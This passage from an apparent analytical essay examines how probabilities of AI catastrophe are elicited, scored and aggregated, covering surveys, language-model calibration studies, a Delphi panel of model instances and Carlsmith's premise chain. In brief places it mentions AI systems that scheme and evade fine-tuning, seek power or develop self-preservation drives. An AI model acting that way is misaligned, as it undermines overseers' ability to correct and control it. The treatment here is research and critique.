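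The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which of them moved the answers. Readers disagreed about this in the discussion of FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One expected that a list of very unlikely events would lower answers more than the switch to odds. Another thought odds alone would lower them, because people mostly see odds in contexts such as lotteries, while they see percentages in contexts such as elections. An experiment could separate the two effects by testing each format with and without examples.

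The test also covered only the public. The format may affect the answers of AI risk experts and superforecasters less, because many of the experts already had a number in mind and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. The AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. If the other format lowered their answers by a factor of 100, far less than it lowered the public's, that median would become 0.03%. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He added that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

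When authors describe probabilities in words, readers supply their own numbers. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, showed people sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. The panel assigns a numerical range to each of its probability words, so "very likely", for example, means more than 90%. Across 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the numerical range appeared beside the word, readers interpreted the terms more accurately and distinguished them better.

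If the same pattern holds for AI, readers of a developer's report will take "very unlikely" to mean a larger risk than the developer intended. A reader and a developer can then agree that an outcome is "very unlikely" without noticing that their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten. Some might still welcome the higher reading as a margin of safety.

Replacing numerical probabilities with words can lose real information about which events will happen. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, rounded them into a few broad categories matching the verbal expressions that analysts commonly use, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring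 rule. This result is evidence against a common reason for preferring words, which is that numbers suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

This is good evidence against dismissing all precise probabilities as false precision, since world politics is a messy subject, but it doesn't show that every precise number deserves trust. The tournament's forecasters answered many questions and learned how they had done. Friedman and his co-authors could test the value of the extra detail only because the events had resolved, so nobody can run the same test on a 3.7% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

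### Language models estimating their own accuracy

Safety researchers have begun to use language models to make estimates, partly because a model can answer the same question hundreds of times at little cost. Several studies have therefore tested models the way psychologists test people.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The hard-easy effect appeared here too. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they scored 58.6% on average, and nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The figures exclude 54 answers in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe". They also cover only questions that every model answered in a usable form, which reduced the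 230 logic puzzles to 86.

One of the six sets, *LifeEval*, was built for the study and controls difficulty exactly. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the correct probability for any guess. The models reported an average confidence of 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

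Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence tracked difficulty fully and 1 means it did not change at all. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, scored 0.996, so its confidence barely changed as questions got harder. The six conventional chat models averaged 0.73, and the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17. The reasoning models' average confidence on LifeEval was 53.5%, and their actual accuracy was 54.2%.

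In the one-year result, the models were too sure of their guesses, and for the same reason they overstated the probability of an unlikely event, giving it a one in three chance when the actual chance was about one in ten. A similar compression towards the middle could raise estimates of catastrophe, because the event is rare, and raise confidence in a safety argument, because the question is hard. The same bias would then overstate the danger of AI in one case and understate it in the other. This is a conjecture, and the FRI follow-up shows that a different question format can sharply lower answers about rare events.

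Rounding also limits how well models can estimate small risks. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' answers were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. Rounding did little harm there because most of the true probabilities were well away from zero. But an estimator that only uses multiples of 5% can't express a probability between 0 and 5%, and nearly all disagreements about safety cases are about probabilities in that range.

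Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models the same 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times. Each question had four options. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence.

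ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards knowing the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had reported 82.7% confidence on every question, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 ≈ 0.143 without distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. Its real score was 0.040 better than that. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, so the same calculation gives 0.208, and the volunteer beat it by 0.103. The model knew more answers, while the person had a much better idea of which answers to trust. With only one volunteer, the comparison says little about people in general, but it does undercut the conclusion that the best models match human calibration.

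The random-guessing benchmark has the same weakness. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24, which is worse than the benchmark. But no calibrated forecaster can score worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, must be seriously miscalibrated. It was among the most recent models in the study, and it did worse than Google's previous generation.

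### Predicting success before trying

In a quiz, the model rates its confidence after producing an answer, but planning and risk assessment usually require a prediction before the attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on such predictions, and every model they tested was overconfident in all three.

The first experiment used 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task, and separately tried to solve it. All the models overestimated how often they would succeed. Most still gave higher probabilities, on average, to the tasks they solved than to those they failed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

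The second experiment added a financial penalty for failure. A model received nine offers of work in a row, earning $1 for each task it completed and losing $1 for each accepted task it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, which meant that accepting everything would earn nothing on average. They ran 512 such sequences, in which the model could see its earlier results. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to roughly half and was making money. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models remained overconfident after failing half the time.

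The models chose roughly as a rational decision-maker would with the same probabilities. Their losses came from probabilities that were too high. Similarly, a company's careful rule for when to release a model gives little protection if the risk estimate it relies on is too low.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 multi-step software repair tasks and estimated their chance of success after each step. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident on average as it worked through a task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with it. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

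That last result contrasts with LifeEval, where reasoning models were far better calibrated. A plausible explanation is that a model can work out a LifeEval answer from mortality statistics, which it may have seen in training, but has no similar statistics for its own chance of fixing a particular piece of software. If so, longer reasoning helps most where a base rate is known, which is rare in risk assessments of new AI systems. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for comparison, so their experiments can't show whether engineers would have predicted their own success any better.

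### A panel made from one model

Barrett and colleagues used a language model to estimate the doubts in a safety case. They adapted the *Delphi method*, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. It ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more influence to instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

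Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. All had opened after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the Metaculus community's and, on these questions, better calibrated, even though the human forecasters sometimes had more than six months of extra news.

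The result is encouraging, but the panel could be better calibrated without being a better forecaster, like Ben with his 50% forecasts. Moving probabilities towards the middle can improve calibration while discarding information about which events will happen. A comparison of Brier scores would show whether that happened here. The sample is also small. Forecasts were more likely to be wrong on questions where the instances disagreed more. Disagreement would therefore be a useful warning sign, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

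Barrett and colleagues then had the panel estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack template would hold. They repeated the whole process ten times:

| Defeater | Average estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
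| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a system down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 points |
| Developers see little of how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 points |
| The model schemes and evades fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Barrett and colleagues see the small spread between runs as an advantage, because human experts often disagree widely and outsiders can't rerun their judgments. But answers can be reproducible without being calibrated, since every run may be wrong in the same direction by about the same amount.

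Suppose each instance's estimate contains an error of about 14 points that all instances share because they have the same training, plus a random error of about the same size. Averaging 50 instances shrinks the random error to 14 ÷ √50, or about 2 points, but leaves the shared error unchanged. Repeated 50-instance averages would differ by about 2 points while being wrong by about 14. Adding instances would make the averages agree more closely without making them more accurate. Assigning roles helps only if an instance playing an economist draws on different information from one playing a policy analyst. Giving the steadiest instances the most weight also rewards consistency rather than accuracy.

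The table gives some reason to suspect a shared tendency. Seven different doubts received estimates between 62% and 73%, with so much overlap between runs that their order means little. All seven may be about equally likely, but a model that answered "about two-thirds" to any reasonable-sounding criticism would produce the same table. Barrett and colleagues wanted the estimates to help developers decide which doubts to investigate first, but the panel separated only the doubt about scheming from the rest.

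The validation questions also differ from the ones in the safety case. Metaculus questions have a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome, but "Developers have incentives not to shut a system down" has neither, so nobody could check whether 67% was a good estimate. Barrett and colleagues call their confidence in the method preliminary and suggest adding human experts to the panel, whose errors would at least have different sources from the models' errors.

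Further rounds of discussion may not remove a shared error either. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models and privately asked each side for its chance of winning. The average rose from 73% in the opening round to 83% in the last, although the two sides' true chances must add up to 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or higher. Models that debated a copy of themselves, and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, still moved from 50% to 57%. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chances at 65% on average. The debates show that reading counter-arguments can leave a model more certain than before, though a Delphi panel's estimates may not drift in the same way because the panel has no sides to defend.

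### What is missing from the experiments

None of these studies tests people who write safety cases on a real question about catastrophe. Most participants, human or machine, answered short questions unrelated to their own work, and the researchers could look up the answers. Safety case authors spend months on a single argument about a system they know well, and their employer usually wants to release it. Knowing the system should improve their estimates, but wanting a particular conclusion could make them worse. For that reason, Barrett and colleagues expect familiar biases such as overconfidence and groupthink to affect safety cases. They base this on general psychology, since nobody has measured how strong either influence is among these authors.

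A closer test is possible without waiting for a disaster. One team could plant hidden flaws in some of a set of AI models, and several other teams could write a safety case for each model and state their confidence in it. Because the first team would know where it had planted flaws, enough cases would show whether claims made with 95% confidence were wrong one time in twenty or one time in three. The test would probably make the other teams look better calibrated than they are, because it would only plant flaws that somebody had already thought of.

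## Published probabilities of AI catastrophe and how they were made

Nobody can yet check a probability of AI catastrophe against outcomes, so readers have to judge it by how it was made. Some published figures are personal judgments. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his view alongside that of Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure has no deadline and no such condition, so someone who thinks regulation or a slowdown is fairly likely could accept both.

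Statements like these come mostly from people who want to share their views. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recently published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. A survey can include people who are less eager to speak, and all respondents answer the same question.

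### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest and longest-running series of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Each received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines would exist, respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

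| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The third row gives a higher probability than the first, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But with samples this large, chance alone would produce a 3.2-point gap between the means less than one time in a hundred, and the two medians were the same in the 2022 survey. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

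The fourth row has the opposite problem. Its question assumes that very powerful AI exists, which should raise the chance of disaster or leave it unchanged, but it produced the lowest mean. Respondents may have understood "extremely bad" differently, or been more cautious when they also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes. The mean estimate was 9% or 19% depending on the question.

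The effect of the answer format could be much larger, given the 600,000-fold drop among members of the public who answered in odds. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace doubts that this undermines the researchers' answers. Grace argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest, even though they have had more time to compare AI with other unlikely dangers. The second argument is better, because members of the public answered 5% for extinction from any cause when asked for a percentage, so people whose answers would be tiny in another format don't always round to 0% or 1%.

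#### What the median hides

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 survey of researchers gave a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and the median was the same in 2022 and 2023. The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

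Most of the apparent doubling of the median probably comes from respondents choosing round numbers. They tend to answer 1%, 5% or 10%, and seldom 7%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises by a few percentage points to reach half. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024 across all three wordings.

The median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in 2024 a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. At least a quarter of the respondents must be badly wrong, since no single figure is close to both 1% and 25%.

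The method used to combine such different answers into one figure can affect the result more than the answers themselves. For three people at the quartiles, who say 1%, 10% and 25%, the arithmetic mean is 12% and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three figures multiplied together) is 6.3%. If a fourth person says 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean falls to 9% and the geometric mean to 0.7%. The highest estimates have the most influence on an arithmetic mean, and the lowest on a geometric mean. Neither is obviously the correct summary, so a published average should be accompanied by the method and the spread of answers.

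#### Who answers

In the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of the responses after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers are more willing than others to answer, the results overstate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection in its 2023 survey by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying respondents. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. The best check was the median among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. It was 5%, the same as the headline figure, so enthusiasts didn't produce that figure.

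If people who have barely considered the question have the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%, that figure may not reflect much expertise. They may have picked 5% because it sounds small without sounding dismissive.

Selection can have a large effect where nobody guards against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event on the subject, averaged 50.5% on an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Selection explains only part of the gap between their average and the researchers', because the question differed slightly and the audience answered more than two years later.

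The AI Impacts sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws on, as Portfolio notes. Their views may differ. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than researchers at those companies. Company researchers have seen more of the newest systems, but they may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

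#### Why researchers disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' estimates of AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, to ask how far they agreed with nine statements, and 111 responded. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

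If views on risk come in two clusters, the median can be unstable. Suppose 51 of 100 people say 1% and the other 49 say 25%. The median is 1%, but if two people switch from 1% to 25%, it becomes 25%. A large sample also contains less independent information than it seems to, because everyone in a cluster shares the same few assumptions, and if those are wrong, they will all be wrong together.

Field's survey also shows that experts can appear more or less worried depending on the question. In it, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, but a newspaper could use either figure alone to describe what experts think.

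Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the disagreement, because the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in which Field took part, so comparisons between professions are weak.

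#### Figures that lose their questions

A report can misstate what its survey measured. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as a plain probability, and the institute corrected it after criticism. The two differ because an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also be certain that most of the panel would not.

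*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in its title matches the researchers' 2024 median but adds little evidence for that figure. The models learned from text that includes earlier surveys and the debate around them, so they may be repeating published opinion rather than confirming it.

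### Multiplying the premises of an argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Breaking the question into steps makes the reasoning visible, unlike a survey answer.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
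| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe versions that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

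Carlsmith's answer was therefore about 5%. Nobody can distinguish a 40% chance from a 50% chance on premises like these, so it is worth seeing how far the result moves. Lowering each of the first five probabilities by ten points gives

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.95 ≈ 0.018,

or about 2%. Raising each of them by ten points gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.120,

or 12%. Small changes in the same direction move the result by a factor of more than six. If each of the five figures had its own independent error of about ten points, some would cancel out, and the result would typically fall between about 3% and 8%. An author who is generally too optimistic or too pessimistic will make errors that don't cancel.

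In May 2022, about a year after first releasing the report, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Adding eight percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises would raise the total above 10%. The change doubled his headline estimate but was well within the original figure's uncertainty. Estimates varied far more among the philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers who reviewed the report, whose totals from the same premises ranged from far below 1% to above 70%.

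#### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this method pushes estimates down, a mistake he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His best-known example is a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. One outcome can't show that 2% was the wrong forecast, but a candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than expected, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be well above 50%.

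Forgetting to update in this way is one of three errors that Yudkowsky describes. Another is reluctance to state probabilities close to 100%. If six premises should each be given 95%, their product is 74%, but a cautious author who gives each one 80% gets 26%. The third is leaving out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith's product covers catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power, and so excludes, for example, a war fought with AI-designed weapons.

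Carlsmith avoided the first error at least in form, because he made each probability conditional on the earlier premises. It is harder to tell whether he fully imagined a world in which those premises had come true. On the second error, caution can also raise the product, since an author who gives 10% to a premise that deserves 1% makes the total ten times too high. The objection is therefore a reason to check each premise, and someone who thinks the total is too low should be able to say which probability to raise.

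Estimating the probability of catastrophe directly isn't clearly better than estimating it through a chain of premises, since direct answers in the surveys are unstable. Researchers could compare the two methods on questions that resolve within a year or two, asking some forecasters for a single probability and others for a probability for each premise.

### Listing many routes to disaster

Listing different ways something could happen can raise people's estimates of how likely it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in 1994 by asking people about causes of death. On average, one group put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. Others, who were given no extra facts, estimated heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73%.

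A large expert study published in June 2026 used such a list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than

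1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

or 85% within about five years. If a single event would set off all 18 together, the chance could be only slightly above 10%. The same ratings are therefore compatible with near-certainty and with a fairly modest risk, and a reader can't tell which one the experts believed.

The categories overlap. One serious cyberattack could fall under dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, a threshold far below extinction. The overlap is less of a problem for comparing the 24 risks, which was the study's purpose. Anyone who wants an overall probability needs to ask the experts for it directly and publish any mismatch with the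 separate figures.

A higher total isn't always a mistake, because a list may remind people of dangers they had overlooked. Short lists have the opposite effect. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start, and removed several major causes from some copies. People who saw the shorter list assigned too little probability to "all other problems", and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A safety case that lists only a few ways a model could cause harm may underestimate the risk for the same reason.

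### Models that turn test results into harm

The most detailed recent estimates concern more familiar harms. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers led by SaferAI, a French non-profit, built nine models of cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps taken from a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models playing experts, estimate each of these quantities from an AI system's score on two benchmarks of hacking ability. A computer then draws values at random from their uncertainty ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total harm.

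A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly harm is

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million.

Experts then judge that an AI system with a certain benchmark score would increase the number of groups by 20%, the attacks each group attempts by 50%, the success rate by 40% and the damage per successful attack by 10%. Together, these multiply the harm by 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.1 ≈ 2.8, to about $28 million.

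If the experts are 90% sure that each of their four original estimates is within a factor of three of the true value, and their errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3^√4 = 9 either way. The 90% range for the harm without AI then runs from about $1.1 million to $90 million. If all four estimates are too high together or too low together, the range runs from about $120,000 to $810 million. With independent errors, an author could correctly publish either the median of $10 million or the mean of about $24 million, which is higher because a few very bad possibilities pull it up.

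Estimating only how much difference AI makes removes some of this uncertainty, because the multiplier of 2.8 doesn't depend on how many criminal groups there are now. It still depends on the experts' judgments about AI. If each of the four increases could be anything from zero to twice the stated size, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1, meaning the AI system does no additional harm, to about 6.

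False precision in such a model is most likely to enter at the step from benchmark score to harm. Evaluators can measure the score to within a few points, but that step still relies on expert opinion. Running more random draws makes the resulting curve smoother without improving that opinion. Once AI systems solve nearly every task in a benchmark, the score can barely rise, and the experts have to guess what further progress would mean.

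These models are easier to check than estimates of extinction because criminals attack companies every year. Researchers can compare predicted attack numbers and losses with the actual ones, although victims don't report every attack. Over time, these comparisons could show whether the ranges are too narrow, but they would be much less useful for judging predictions about a kind of attack that has never happened.

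### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a July 2024 essay that governments should give no weight to existing probabilities of extinction from AI. They consider three ways of justifying a probability. The first is to count past events, as insurers do, but no set of past events is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The third is personal judgment, which people can trust when the forecaster has a good record. However, a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with very rare events, because an estimate of a rare event can be wrong by a factor of a hundred and hardly affect the forecaster's score. Narayanan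 and Kapoor don't claim that the risk is zero, and they recommend policies that would be useful even if it were negligible.

The weaknesses they describe are real, and nearly every figure above is an example of at least one of them. What follows for governments is less clear. AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing, because a decision to hurry a technology or to regulate it already depends on a guess about its dangers. Suppose that a safety rule would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the rule. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the rule is worth having if

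0.5 × *p* × 1,000 > 1, so *p* > 0.2%.

A government that rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as if the probability were below 0.2%, and nobody can challenge that estimate unless someone states it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer to this. A decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold, which depends on another guess about how well the rule would work. A government could also reject the rule for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a belief that it shouldn't restrict people's freedom over a danger it can't demonstrate. And some measures, such as better defences against cyberattacks, are worth adopting at almost any probability of extinction, although a government that adopts only those has still decided against the others.

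The argument also applies to low estimates. If nobody can justify a 10% risk of extinction, nobody can justify 0.01% by the same methods, and treating the risk as zero is no better supported. Even if their forecasts are inaccurate, the surveys contradict the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, as long as respondents said what they thought.

Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts of advanced AI as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a surprise attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also point out that a government can do little with a 20% chance of some event unless it knows how its own choices would change that figure. This is sensible advice for drawing up plans, but budgets are limited, and deciding how much to spend on each scenario still requires estimates of how likely it is.

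How much precision a government needs depends on the decision. For the rule with a threshold of 0.2%, the exact figure hardly matters, since about three-quarters of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or more. The main worry would be that a different answer format would have produced much lower figures. A more expensive rule, worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 8%, would have been rejected based on the 2023 median for the general question but accepted based on the 2024 median. It would also have been accepted in 2023 if the government had used the question about losing control of AI instead.

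## Forecasts about AI that have been scored

Some of the people who have given probabilities of AI catastrophe have also forecast events that researchers could check within three years. They did so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. FRI scored the forecasts on those questions and checked whether forecasters' accuracy was related to how worried they were about AI.

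### The tournament and its risk estimates

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. FRI then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. After another round of debate, everyone submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

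FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and offered prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. It couldn't reward accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so for every date after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants give their own forecast and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and those whose predictions are closest score highest. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed this method for subjects where feedback comes too slowly.

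Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to take other views seriously, but it can't detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose the true risk is 5% and nearly all participants say 0.5%. Someone who works out the true risk still gets the best score by predicting that the others will say 0.5%.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
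|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The expert medians come from only about 30 people. The superforecaster medians come from 88, eight more than FRI's count for the whole tournament.

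The experts' median probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Survival to 2030 will provide little evidence about which group forecast better, because the experts gave it a 99.98% chance and the superforecasters 99.9999%.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though that expert group had only five members. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this. Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting one another, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are also a small community whose members have often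 discussed forecasts together.

The two groups disagreed less about how to spend money. When FRI asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among different dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. They may have believed that AI safety was underfunded compared with other causes.

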